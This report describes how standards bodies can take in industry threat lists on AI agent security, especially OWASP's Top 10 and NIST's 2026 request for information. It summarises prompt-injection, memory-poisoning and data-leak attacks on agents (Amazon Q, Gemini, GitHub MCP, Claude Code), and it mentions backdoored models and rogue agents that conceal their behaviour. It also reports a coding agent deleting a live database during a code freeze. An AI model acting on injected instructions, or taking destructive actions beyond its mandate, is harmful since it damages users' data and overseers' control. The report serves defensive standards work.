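# How standards bodies can use industry working groups' material on threats to AI agents

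## The standards bodies, the industry working groups and the threats to AI agents

An AI agent system, or "agent", is one or more generative AI models plus software that gives them tools to take actions. For example, a chatbot that can only explain a refund policy becomes an agent when software connects its model to the payment system so that it can issue refunds itself.

Organisations that build or buy AI agents can get security guidance from standards bodies and industry working groups. Standards bodies, in the broad sense used here, are organisations whose frameworks others treat as a reference. They include the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American non-profit MITRE and formal bodies such as ISO. Industry working groups are more loosely organised groups of company staff, researchers and volunteers who write security documents together.

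Industry working groups were early to address threats to AI agents. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, published a taxonomy of these threats in February 2025. NIST published the page for its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) a year later. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued joint guidance in May 2026. A standards body that takes up the subject now therefore has a large amount of industry text to draw on, much of it written by people whose employers sell agents or products to secure them. It must decide how much of that text it can use, and in what form.

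### Why agents face threats that ordinary software lacks

Ordinary software mostly keeps its code separate from the data it processes, but a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any email or web page the system fetches as one run of text. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in the model's input so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or the user's. The attacker can do this without interacting with the model directly, for example by hiding a sentence in a document that the agent later opens. Prompt injection still ranks first in OWASP's 2026 list of risks for applications built on large language models (LLMs), as SC Media reported in *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

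In a plain chatbot the damage from an injected instruction often ends with a bad answer. Agents have four features that carry it further.

Tools let an AI agent act on the text it reads. In 2025 an attacker got a destructive prompt into Amazon Q, a coding assistant. The prompt relied on the assistant's ordinary file and cloud commands to do the deleting, so the attacker needed no conventional malware.

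An attack on an AI agent can last beyond one session because many agents keep notes between sessions. In an attack on Google's Gemini, a researcher used hidden instructions in a document to make the assistant store false facts about its user, which it could then draw on in later conversations. Web security has a similar problem with malicious scripts that a site stores and serves to later visitors. Developers can identify and remove those scripts by their syntax, but this doesn't work on a false memory written as an ordinary sentence.

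Delegated permissions matter because an agent typically acts with its user's access rights. Researchers demonstrated this with a tool that connects agents to the code-hosting site GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of linking agents to outside services. They posted a message containing malicious instructions in a public project. An agent that read the message and had access to the user's private projects copied private data into public view. The user had granted the access needed for each step, so GitHub had no reason to refuse any of them.

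Interaction between agents gives attackers routes that nobody designed. For example, a purchasing agent might pay an invoice because a forged message, apparently from the finance agent, approved it, even though each agent worked as built. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a preprint reported on by Poireault (2026) in *Infosecurity Europe*, argues that agents together can discover new tools and chain them while running, which creates openings for attack that a design-time review will miss. If that is right, even a careful threat list for single agents will be incomplete.

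### What the standards bodies publish, and with what force

NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce. Its guidance is voluntary for private companies, though federal agencies must apply some of it, and contracts and laws often refer to it. Three kinds of NIST text matter for agents: taxonomies, control catalogues and overlays. A taxonomy sorts a subject into named classes and defines each; NIST has one for attacks on machine learning. A control catalogue lists safeguards, called controls, that an organisation can put in place and an assessor can check. "Least privilege", the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs, is a control in NIST's main catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. An overlay selects controls from a catalogue and adjusts them for one kind of system. An overlay for agents might keep least privilege and add that an agent's access expires when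 its task ends.

NIST also publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a risk process that organises an institution's work under the headings Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. ("Map" here means working out a system's context and risks, not matching one document's items to another's.) For agents, NIST describes its role as holding technical meetings and analysing gaps in order to write voluntary guidelines that "inform industry-led standardization". So NIST does not expect to write every standard for agents itself, and its plan has included industry text from the start.

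MITRE runs research centres for the US government and maintains two public knowledge bases of attacker behaviour. ATT&CK covers attacks on computer systems generally, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems. Both list techniques, each of which is one way an attacker can reach a goal, and group them by goal. Nobody has to comply with either knowledge base, but they are influential because security teams and vendors label what they detect with MITRE's technique numbers. New techniques therefore appear in products soon after MITRE adds them. MITRE and NIST are legally separate, but they work together. In December 2025 NIST announced two AI centres, one for manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberthreats, and MITRE operates both (MITRE, 2025).

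Formal standards bodies work by committee and vote. ISO publishes international standards that national bodies approve, including many computing standards published jointly with its sister organisation, IEC. The European Union recognises three standards organisations, ETSI, CEN and CENELEC, and the last two usually work together as CEN-CENELEC. Their standards are also voluntary, but when the European Commission formally cites one under an EU law, a product that meets the standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements.

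Formal standards separate normative text, which an organisation must follow to claim conformity, from informative text, which only helps the reader. The same threat entry can therefore be an example in an informative annex or the basis of a requirement that a company pays an auditor to check. By its own account, OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a separate project from its work on agents, shaped the international AI security standard ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft security standard for the EU AI Act, which suggests that industry text already influences formal standards.

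### Artificial intelligence becomes "super intelligence"

A search for "AI" will now miss some of NIST's recent work. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal agencies are to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead.

According to the law firm Wiley Rein, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the change covers official correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents from that date on. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and previously issued documents stay as they are until someone amends them. For the purposes of the order, SI includes AI as existing statute defines it: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. According to Stanciuc (2026), in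 *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, the president also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, so the scope could still change.

"Superintelligence" is an awkward choice of word because AI developers typically use it for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) noted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. In a NIST title, "SI system" means any AI system, including a customer-service bot. Giella also found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

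NIST quickly adopted the term "super intelligence" (SI). By 30 September it had retitled its AI topic page, first published in 2017, *Super intelligence*, though the AI Risk Management Framework kept its old name there. On 9 December NIST (2026) released a draft of the framework's successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which has the same four headings as the original. New NIST drafts use the term from the start, such as Special Publication 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

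The agency's AI centre has changed its name twice. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under a plan that NIST (2025) presented to its advisers that June. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The second change left nearly the same wording for its role as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research. CAISSI's tasks also include helping industry develop voluntary standards and working to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". A working group in Europe or Asia might reasonably ask how that last task affects the way its material is received.

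Differences in terminology make documents harder to compare. Wiley Rein warned that federal terms may diverge from those in international standards, state laws and company compliance programmes, all of which say "AI". A table that links an OWASP entry to a NIST document now has to include both the federal term and "AI".

### The working groups that supply the material

OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative supplies the most material on threats to AI agents. It is part of the OWASP GenAI Security Project, which began with a Top 10 list for LLM applications and then expanded to other work, according to OWASP slides hosted by NIST. In September, OWASP (2026) said the project's community had more than 30,000 members and named four new sponsors: F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo. Security companies also supply much of the project's leadership. For example, Keren Katz, who co-led the Top 10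 for agents, managed AI security at the vendor Tenable when the list came out.

Besides lists, the initiative has produced a threat-modelling guide, a quarterly survey of security products and FinBot, a deliberately vulnerable application that people practise on. *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework* (Poireault, 2026) covers the initiative's framework, released in June 2026, for comparing the maturity of an organisation's governance with its adoption of agents. The same month OWASP set up an Agentic Research Council to bring in academics, and in September it added an Agent Control Standard.

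Four other groups matter, and they differ in what they are good for.

- The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an alliance of large technology companies and AI developers, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, under the standards consortium OASIS Open. It publishes papers and tools on securing AI systems, including design principles for agents.
- The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit with cloud providers, security vendors and their customers as members, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a set of controls, and MAESTRO, a method for modelling threats to agents.
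- The OpenID Foundation maintains OpenID Connect, the protocol behind many "sign in with" buttons. Identity companies and large platforms take part, and its work on agents concerns how an agent proves who it is and on whose behalf it acts.
- The Open Secure AI Alliance applies the open-source model to AI defence. It released its SAFE guidelines and a set of open agent-security tools in August 2026, as Kerravala (2026) described in *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat*, an article that gives Nvidia and Cisco a prominent place.

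The industry working groups' memberships overlap. Matt Saner of Amazon Web Services, a leader in CoSAI, also reviewed OWASP's Top 10 for agents, and Ken Huang, who created MAESTRO, contributed to it. Agreement between two groups' documents is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person may have written the matching passages in both.

### The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

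The best-known of these documents is the Top 10 that OWASP (2025) released in December 2025, after more than a year of work with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. It has ten threat entries, each with a description, examples and mitigations:

- **ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack:** an attacker redirects what the agent is trying to do, usually through text that the agent reads.
- **ASI02, Tool Misuse:** the agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way.
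- **ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse:** leaked or excessive credentials let the agent act beyond its intended scope.
- **ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities:** a tool, plug-in or other component that the agent loads is compromised.
- **ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution:** a request in plain language ends with the agent running an attacker's code.
- **ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning:** false or hostile content in the agent's memory distorts its later behaviour.
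- **ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication:** forged messages between agents misdirect them.
- **ASI08, Cascading Failures:** one false signal spreads through connected systems and grows.
- **ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation:** a confident, polished explanation leads a person to approve something harmful.
- **ASI10, Rogue Agents:** an agent conceals its behaviour or acts on aims that nobody gave it.

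In their launch article, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario cite a named incident for six of the ten entries and describe the other four (ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 and ASI09) only in general terms. They also insist that the ten "are not theoretical risks", which the article supports better for some entries than for others. They list the GitHub case under ASI04, as a supply-chain problem, although the case illustrates excessive permissions (ASI03) just as well. Anyone who maps the entries to another framework will have to account for this overlap.

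The list was still in its first edition in August 2026, according to CyberSaint's *What Is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI?*. OWASP's newest agent document in November was a builder's guide, *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, not a new Top 10. But OWASP launched the first edition at a London summit and scheduled another there for 9 December 2026, so anyone citing the list should check for a newer edition first. The companion list for LLM applications got a 2026 edition in August, which maps its risks to NIST, ATLAS and the agent list (OWASP, 2026).

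### Which deliverable fits which framework

Working groups call nearly everything they publish a framework or a standard, so a standards body can more usefully distinguish these publications by what a single item in each one describes.

| Deliverable | What one item describes | Example | What it can feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat list | Something that can go wrong | OWASP's Top 10 for agents | A taxonomy, or the part of a risk process that identifies risks |
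| Technique catalogue | One way for an attacker to reach a goal | A security company's collection of observed attack methods | A knowledge base such as ATLAS |
| Control set | A safeguard that an assessor can check | The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix | A control catalogue or an overlay |
| Test suite | An attack or task to run against a system | Attack scenarios built on FinBot | Evaluation methods, and checks that a control works |

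OWASP's entries often do not match MITRE's techniques. Cascading Failures (ASI08) describes a consequence, so MITRE could not list it as a technique without first identifying what the attacker did to start the cascade. Rogue Agents (ASI10) may involve no attacker. In OWASP's example, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze. Both entries still fit easily into a risk process.

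Turning a threat description into a control requires further writing. For Agent Goal Hijack, Trent recommends separating system instructions from all external data and treating retrieved text as untrusted until the system has validated it. This is sensible advice for an engineer, but a control catalogue also has to specify what counts as validation and what evidence an assessor should ask for.

### The steps of the task

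A standards body first receives a threat entry through a public comment, a submitted case or a staff member who sits in the working group, and records which version it received and from whom. It then judges whether the attack works, whether the evidence goes beyond one vendor's demonstration, and whether the description is clear enough to apply.

The standards body then chooses how to use the entry. It can adopt the entry with meaning and wording essentially unchanged, or adapt it by rewriting, splitting, merging or narrowing it. It can also map the two texts, recording how their items relate without changing either one. It can also simply cite the source, or decline the entry. It then publishes the result, showing where the text came from and whether it is normative or informative.

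The last step, maintenance, is ongoing because working groups revise their material on their own schedule. When OWASP released the Top 10, it also issued version 1.1 of its older threat taxonomy to align the two, and everyone who had mapped to the earlier version had to check their mappings.

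## How industry material reaches a standards body

A standards body's staff need to know who sent a threat entry, when they sent it, and what evidence supports it. How much the staff can find out depends largely on how the entry reached them. In January 2026 NIST asked for material on AI agents through a request for information (RFI), a public notice in which a US agency asks for evidence and views before it drafts anything. Working groups can also comment on drafts, fill in contribution forms, join research consortia or submit material through ISO and IEC. Some working groups have members who also take part in the standards body's work.

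### The request for information of January 2026

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's daily gazette, on 8 January 2026, under docket number NIST-2025-0035. NIST's AI centre, then called CAISI, set a deadline of 9 March for responses.

The centre limited the request to agents that can change something lasting outside the agent system itself, for example by sending an email or deleting a database. It asked about the risks that come from having a machine-learning model inside such a system, and named three sources of them:

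- attacks through data, either during training (data poisoning) or in use (indirect prompt injection, through material that the agent fetches)
- models with backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that someone planted on purpose
- models that nobody has tampered with but that still do damage, for example by meeting the letter of a goal in a way its author did not want

The last of these covers cases like OWASP's Rogue Agents entry.

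NIST set aside flaws that agents share with other software, such as weak authentication. It also did not want general material on generative AI security, advice on chatbots and document-retrieval systems that do not act on their own, or comments on criminals using agents for cyberattacks, unless the respondent tied the material directly to agent security. A working group therefore had to choose which of its material to submit. For example, its description of memory poisoning was relevant only if it covered an agent that could act on the false memory, rather than a plain chatbot.

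The questions fell under five headings:

1. **Threats:** what is unique to agents, how the threats vary with an agent's design and change over time, and what systems of several agents add.
2. **Security practices:** which controls help, how mature they are, and how to patch an agent.
3. **Assessment:** how to find weaknesses and detect incidents, and what model developers should tell the companies that build on their models.
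4. **Deployment environments:** how to restrict and monitor the places where an agent acts, and how to undo what it has done.
5. **Other considerations:** where government help is most urgent, what to research, and what other countries and other fields are doing.

Industry frameworks fit most naturally under question 2(e). NIST asked which cybersecurity guidelines, frameworks and best practices are most relevant to agents, how widely developers and deployers have adopted them, what hinders adoption, and where existing best practice may not suit agents. To answer the whole question, a group such as OWASP would have to report who uses its list and what difficulties they have with it. This information is harder to produce than another copy of the list, but NIST can learn more from it. NIST also included 2(e) among the nine questions that respondents short of time should answer first.

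NIST took comments only through regulations.gov. It asked respondents to say which questions they were answering and to attach copies of any research that was not widely available. It would post every relevant comment "without change or redaction", so filers had to leave out anything they wanted to keep private. As a result, anyone can check what a company asked for. But public posting probably also kept out some of the best evidence, since few companies will publish the details of an attack on their own agent under their own name.

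### Who answered, and what NIST concluded

Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review for the Technology Policy Institute, counted over 80 substantive comments. Another count puts the total at 932. Both figures could be right if the larger one includes every submission, however short or off-topic. The docket numbers in Wallsten and Oh Lam's list run up to 0535, which suggests that they left out several hundred items.

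AI developers (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic), security and identity companies (CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Okta), banks, defence contractors and many trade associations filed comments. So did researchers at Princeton and Johns Hopkins, California's privacy regulator, and the Japanese national body of the ISO/IEC committee on AI, which submitted through the same public form as everyone else. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* describes filings by two coalitions that wrote from the perspective of companies that use agents.

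OWASP is not in Wallsten and Oh Lam's list of filers, but its Top 10 for agents is among the frameworks the filers cited. The best-known industry list therefore seems to have reached this docket mainly through other people's references. NIST can tell from a reference that somebody finds the list useful, but the reference doesn't include the evidence behind any of the ten entries.

In May, about ten weeks after the deadline, NIST published its own account of the answers as report AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). The report describes wide agreement among commenters that agents present new security threats, that security worries are a barrier to adoption, and that basic cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but need adapting. Commenters wanted the government to offer guidance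 on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards.

Respondents' agreement that agents face new threats is weaker evidence than it seems. NIST had asked what threats were unique to agents and how far they held back adoption, so people who saw no new problem had less reason to respond, and many of those who did respond sell remedies for these threats. The point about adapting old principles is more useful in practice because it gives NIST's staff a place to start.

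### What the commenters asked for

The most common request was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks rather than build a new one. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi, the trade associations ITI and USTelecom, and the research centre CSET all took this position. They wanted overlays or profiles for agents on top of the AI Risk Management Framework, the control catalogue SP 800-53, the Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-218A, which covers secure development of generative AI. A profile fits a general framework to one technology or sector. Cybersecurity Dive reported that trade groups including the Bank Policy Institute, BSA and TechNet also recommended steps such as mapping new guidance to existing NIST publications and publishing reference implementations.

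Large companies have an obvious reason to prefer overlays on existing documents, since their staff and paperwork are already built around them, but the request is still sensible. A security team that already checks least privilege under SP 800-53 can add an agent-specific parameter far more easily than it can learn a second catalogue. However, an overlay can only adjust controls that exist, and some filers argued that the existing guidance on identity is incomplete. They described NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63, as a starting point, but said agents need their own credentials that a company can verify, narrow and revoke at machine speed.

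Indirect prompt injection came out as the leading threat. Perplexity, CrowdStrike, Elastic and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, argued that a company cannot rely on the model to refuse a malicious instruction. They wanted at least one layer outside the model that applies fixed rules, such as a gateway that blocks payments to unknown accounts regardless of the model's output. CSET and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, cited attacks that adapt to a model's defences and get past them more than 90% of the time.

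Many filers recommended least privilege, isolating the agent from other systems, and monitoring it while it runs, though they differed on details. Cognition AI, which makes the coding agent Devin, wanted agents isolated in virtual machines because containers, the lighter alternative, share the core of the host's operating system. ACT, an association of app developers, warned that guidance designed around the resources of the largest cloud companies could exclude small companies.

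Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network asked for a public database of AI vulnerabilities, like the CVE list for ordinary software, and for an extension of MITRE's ATLAS. Anthropic and Microsoft argued that the federal definitions of a security incident do not fit cases where an agent causes harm while doing only what it had permission to do.

### A working group's filing: the OpenID Foundation

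The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is an example of what a working group can offer through this channel. A threat-modelling subgroup of the Foundation's community group on AI and identity wrote it and dated it 6 March, three days before the deadline. The answers use NIST's question numbers, so an official collecting views on question 2(e) can find the relevant answer easily. An appendix lists twelve threats to agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The subgroup identified these threats at a session on 22 January.

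The subgroup's main claim is that the most pressing threat comes from people lending agents their own passwords, keys and login sessions, rather than from clever exploits. Once they do, nobody can tell from the logs whether the agent or the person took an action. Members reported private equity firms whose AI assistants read deal documents under a partner's login, and insurers whose AI agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The filing names none of these firms, so NIST cannot check the reports.

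Different parts of the filing suit different NIST documents. The appendix contains ordinary threat entries, which could go into a taxonomy or help a company identify risks. One describes an agent that selects the most powerful credentials available and uses them beyond what its user intended. This entry is close to OWASP's Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03).

A control catalogue could use the subgroup's logging advice more directly. Whenever an agent receives, passes on or uses a permission, the subgroup wants the system to record who issued it, which agent received it, which person or agent was behind the request, what it allowed, how long it lasted, whether it was narrowed as it was passed on, and what the receiving system finally decided. An assessor can check a log for each of these seven items. The advice that most of an agent's access tokens should expire within minutes is almost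 as easy to check. Members had seen tokens that lasted four months in live systems.

The answer to 2(e) includes unsolved problems, which suit a research agenda better than a catalogue. For example, an agent might serve a chat channel of twelve people with different access rights. Existing frameworks assume one person behind each session, and the subgroup found no mechanism in them for deciding whose rights the agent should have. Extending an old framework may not be enough in such cases.

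The subgroup also disagreed with several companies that wanted a person to approve an agent's important actions. It warned that people who face hundreds of approval requests click through them without reading, and recommended that users set rules in advance for what the agent may do and when it must stop and ask. Its position still allows approvals when the stakes are high, so the disagreement is mostly about how often to ask.

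Several weaknesses limit the filing's use. The subgroup says it has catalogued over twenty ways of obtaining credentials and refers the reader to the appendix, but the appendix lists only twelve threats, three of them under credential theft, so NIST would have to ask for the rest. The subgroup also built on ATT&CK and OWASP's list for LLM applications, so its agreement with them is not independent support. For trust between organisations, it proposes OpenID Federation, the Foundation's own specification, although it presents this as one option.

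### The other ways in

The channels differ in who can use them, in what remains on record and in speed.

| Channel | Who may use it | Record it leaves | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to an RFI | Anyone | A public filing with a docket number | 60 days to file on agents; summary ten weeks later |
| Comment on a draft | Anyone | A comment tied to a passage | Usually several weeks to respond |
| Workshop | Whoever registers and gets a place | A summary of the discussion | Months until the report |
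| Contribution form | Anyone with a technique or case to offer | A credited entry if accepted, often little if not | Until the next release, at least |
| Research consortium | Organisations that sign an agreement | The agreement and whatever the members publish | Months to join, then open-ended |
| ISO/IEC liaison | Organisations that the committee recognises | Committee papers, mostly closed to the public | About three years for a typical standard |
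| ISO/IEC fast track | National bodies and recognised organisations | A ballot and a published standard | About a year if all goes well |
| Staff in both groups | The people concerned | Often none | Immediate |

Comments on a draft come later than answers to an RFI, but they can be more precise, because a working group can propose exact wording for an existing passage. NIST (2026) released a draft of its new taxonomy of attacks on machine learning on 9 November, with comments due by 18 December. The draft has a separate index of attacks on agents, so a commenter can refer to a single item. By this stage, though, its structure is settled. A group that thinks a whole category is missing does better to say so earlier, in response to an RFI or an early concept paper, such as NIST's paper on agent identity, which was open for comment until 2 April.

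Workshops let an agency hear people argue with each other. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a 14 May meeting of more than 400 participants. NIST announced the report on 2 November and listed an update of SP 800-61, its guidance on responding to incidents, as future work. Anthropic and Microsoft had complained about that document in their answers to the RFI. Their complaints may not have prompted the planned update, but a working group can reasonably make the same point in both an RFI response and a workshop.

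Contribution forms suit a group that has documented one attack well and does not want to write a policy paper. MITRE accepts proposed techniques and case studies for its knowledge bases this way, and its staff decide what to include.

Companies can share material with a research consortium that they would never post on a public docket. In November 2023 NIST invited organisations to apply to its AI Safety Institute Consortium, and it announced more than 200 members the following February. Each had to sign a cooperative research agreement. Federal law lets an agency withhold some results of such agreements for up to five years. This makes companies more willing to share, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to trace the source of a passage in later guidance.

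Outside organisations can obtain liaison status at ISO and IEC, which lets them receive a committee's papers and send experts and comments, but not vote. On the fast track, a finished standard goes straight to a late-stage ballot. In the joint ISO/IEC committee on information technology, recognised outside organisations can also submit their own specifications. OASIS, now the parent of the Coalition for Secure AI, submitted the OpenDocument office format this way in November 2005, and ISO published it a year later. The OpenID Foundation has also used this route, for the specifications of OpenID Connect. Both organisations submitted complete technical specifications that software could conform to, and a list of ten threats would have to be made much more exact before it could be submitted this way.

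People who belong to both an industry working group and a standards body pass on ideas faster than any form does. They know why the working group dropped an entry, which the published list never shows, but they may leave no record of what they passed on. Declaring the connection is a simple remedy. In its *NIST RFI Response*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, wrote that industry working groups it belongs to had raised and supported many of the same points.

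### The US rules behind the channels

NIST collects outside material in these ways because of federal rules on standards. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies instead of writing their own, unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. The White House budget office explains how to apply the law in its Circular A-119. Under the circular, a consensus body must be open to interested parties, balance their interests, follow due process, hear appeals and seek general agreement.

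Many working groups do not meet that definition. A group that lets a few leaders settle the final text, with no way to appeal, is not a consensus body, even if its document is good. Agencies can still read, cite and borrow from its work, but the law does not require them to prefer it, so whether they use a threat list depends on its merits. The circular also encourages agency staff to take part in consensus bodies and states that their participation does not mean the agency endorses the result.

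The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers groups that an agency sets up, or in effect runs, to get collective advice. Such a group needs a charter, balanced membership and public notice of its meetings, most of which must be open to the public. These duties don't apply when an agency asks people for their individual views, as in a request for information or a typical workshop, or when it listens to an outside group that manages itself. The OpenID subgroup offered in its filing to help NIST draft guidelines. NIST could accept by asking for comments or meeting individual experts, but if it chose the group's members, set their agenda and asked them for joint recommendations, it would probably have created an advisory committee.

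### What a complete submission contains

Many problems at intake are clerical, such as unclear references to versions. OWASP's Top 10 for agents has "2026" in its title, and its list for LLM applications also has a 2026 edition, so a citation of "the 2026 OWASP Top 10" could refer to either. The OpenID subgroup used two different names for OWASP's LLM list in one filing and gave no edition, so a reader cannot be sure which entries it relied on.

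The subgroup's filing names the subgroup but no individual, so NIST has nobody to question about the four-month tokens and cannot check for overlap with OWASP's authors. The filing also states no licence. NIST can read and cite it, but its posting on a public docket does not by itself give NIST permission to copy the text into its own publication. Respondents can also miss simple instructions. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, did not specify which of NIST's questions it was answering.

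The subgroup's entry on agents that reach for the most powerful credentials is a single sentence in the appendix. To make it a complete submission, its authors would add:

- the title, version and date of the document it comes from, with a copy that will not change
- the authors' names and employers, and a contact who can answer questions
- the licence for the text
- the conditions for the threat, such as an agent with access to both a user's account and an administrator's
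- the evidence, including which product and version they tested, when, the steps they took, and whether anyone else has repeated them
- the earlier work it draws on
- the NIST document and passage it could extend, in this case probably the least-privilege control in SP 800-53
- a way for NIST to learn when the group corrects or withdraws the entry

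## Judging whether a threat entry is sound enough to use

A complete submission can still describe a threat that is vague, unproven or already in the framework under another name. A reviewer can catch most of these problems by checking six things, in this order:

1. The definition is clear enough for two people to sort the same cases in the same way.
2. Someone has shown that the attack works, on a known system.
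3. The framework does not already hold the same threat.
4. The threat falls within the framework's scope.
5. At least one mitigation is specific enough for an assessor to check.
6. The reviewer knows who wrote the entry, and how.

The definition comes first because nobody can collect evidence for a threat they cannot recognise. Failing a test does not always end the review. An entry that duplicates an existing one may still contain a better example, and a loose definition is often quick to fix. But if nobody has made the attack work, the entry belongs on a watch list.

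OWASP's entry on memory and context poisoning (ASI06) is a useful example because it has good supporting material but does not pass every test cleanly.

### A clear definition

A reviewer can test a definition by listing cases, including awkward ones, and checking whether it clearly includes or excludes each one. *Memory and context poisoning*, a lesson from the code-security vendor Snyk, describes ASI06 as an attacker corrupting information that an agent "stores, retrieves, or reuses across tasks and sessions". Its examples of such information include long-term memories, conversation summaries, retrieved documents and messages from other agents.

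Four invented cases show where this description holds up:

- An agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction and obeys it at once. This is goal hijacking (ASI01), since nothing lasts beyond the task.
- An agent saves a false bank account number from an email and pays that account a week later. This is clearly ASI06.
- An agent acts once on a forged message from another agent. Snyk's examples would include it, but so would OWASP's entry on insecure communication between agents (ASI07).
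- A user gives an agent a wrong address by mistake, and the agent remembers it. The harm may be the same, but there is no attacker.

A reviewer could count the forged message in the third case only if the agent keeps it. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), the entry's co-lead writes that the issue is "not just that the model saw something malicious once" but that the corrupted context stays available. The reviewer could therefore narrow the definition to hostile content that an agent system stores and later treats as trustworthy in a separate task or session.

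The reviewer should work from OWASP's own text when making that change, because vendors' summaries emphasise different things. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06*, for example, lists memory that drifts through many small falsehoods separately from false memories that spread between agents.

### Evidence that the attack works

MITRE already has a scale for this test. In September 2025 it added a three-level field called "technique maturity" to ATLAS, as its *Updates* (2025) records. The examples below come from the July 2026 data in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026).

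| Level | What it means | Example involving agents |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique has worked in a research or academic setting | A poisoned tool returns genuine results with hostile instructions mixed in |
| Demonstrated | It has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system | An attacker plants false content in an agent's memory |
| Realized | A threat actor has used it in a real incident | An attacker makes an agent send private data out through one of its tools, such as email |

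Users of the ATLAS website can now filter techniques by maturity. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) presents this as a way to tell emerging threats from mature ones.

A reviewer should rate the narrowest version of a threat that the evidence supports. MITRE rates the general technique of publishing poisoned AI components as "Realized", along with the versions for models and agent tools, but rates the version for datasets as only "Demonstrated". A reviewer who looked up only the general technique would overrate the evidence on datasets.

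The scale's top level, "Realized", requires only one incident, so it doesn't indicate how common or damaging an attack is. The record for memory poisoning lists no references of its own, so a reader who wants to know why MITRE rated it "Demonstrated" has to look for a matching case study.

Some of OWASP's entries fit MITRE's scale badly because its top level requires a threat actor. The cases OWASP cites for its Top 10 for agents include an attacker's intrusion (Amazon Q), researchers' demonstrations (GitHub and Gemini) and an accident (Replit's deletion of a database). The accident did real damage, but it cannot raise Rogue Agents (ASI10) to the top level because no attacker was involved. A standards body that wants to cover accidents needs a second scale, or at least a separate note that harm has occurred without an attacker.

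The evidence for ASI06 is good. OWASP's launch article cites the attack on Gemini's memory, and the entry's co-lead, who works at Cisco, has since described a second case, MemoryTrap, in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. A developer copied a software project, let the agent help and approved the installation of a package. Hostile content then reached the agent's memory and settings, where it could influence later sessions, even in other projects and after a restart. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt, the block of instructions that the model gives the most weight. This change supports the co-lead's account, since a vendor has little reason to change a feature over a flaw it cannot confirm.

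Academic work also provides evidence for this mechanism. *Hidden in Memory*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examines attacks in which a document or web page causes an assistant to store an invented fact about its user. The false memory can go unused for a while and then reappear in several later conversations.

None of these cases involves a criminal using the technique against a victim, so "Demonstrated" is the right level for ASI06. MITRE gives its own entry on memory poisoning the same level.

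### What OWASP's selection method can show

A threat's place in a Top 10 may indicate how common or serious it is, depending on how the working group chose and ordered the entries.

OWASP discloses more about who took part in making the agent list than about how they made decisions. OWASP (2025) calls the list "globally peer-reviewed". Sotiropoulos and colleagues add that contributors made thousands of comments on an early public draft, and that a board of outside experts, including Apostol Vassilev of NIST, gave guidance and feedback. They report no votes, weights or scores, and they do not mention any power for the board to reject an entry, which "peer-reviewed" would imply at a journal. A reader cannot tell from their article whether ASI06 is sixth because of its frequency or its severity, or whether the order is arbitrary.

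In 2025 there was probably too little incident data to support a better method. In OWASP's (2025) press release for the list, one of its supporters, Tal Skverer of Astrix Security, said that production agent systems were "still in their early stages".

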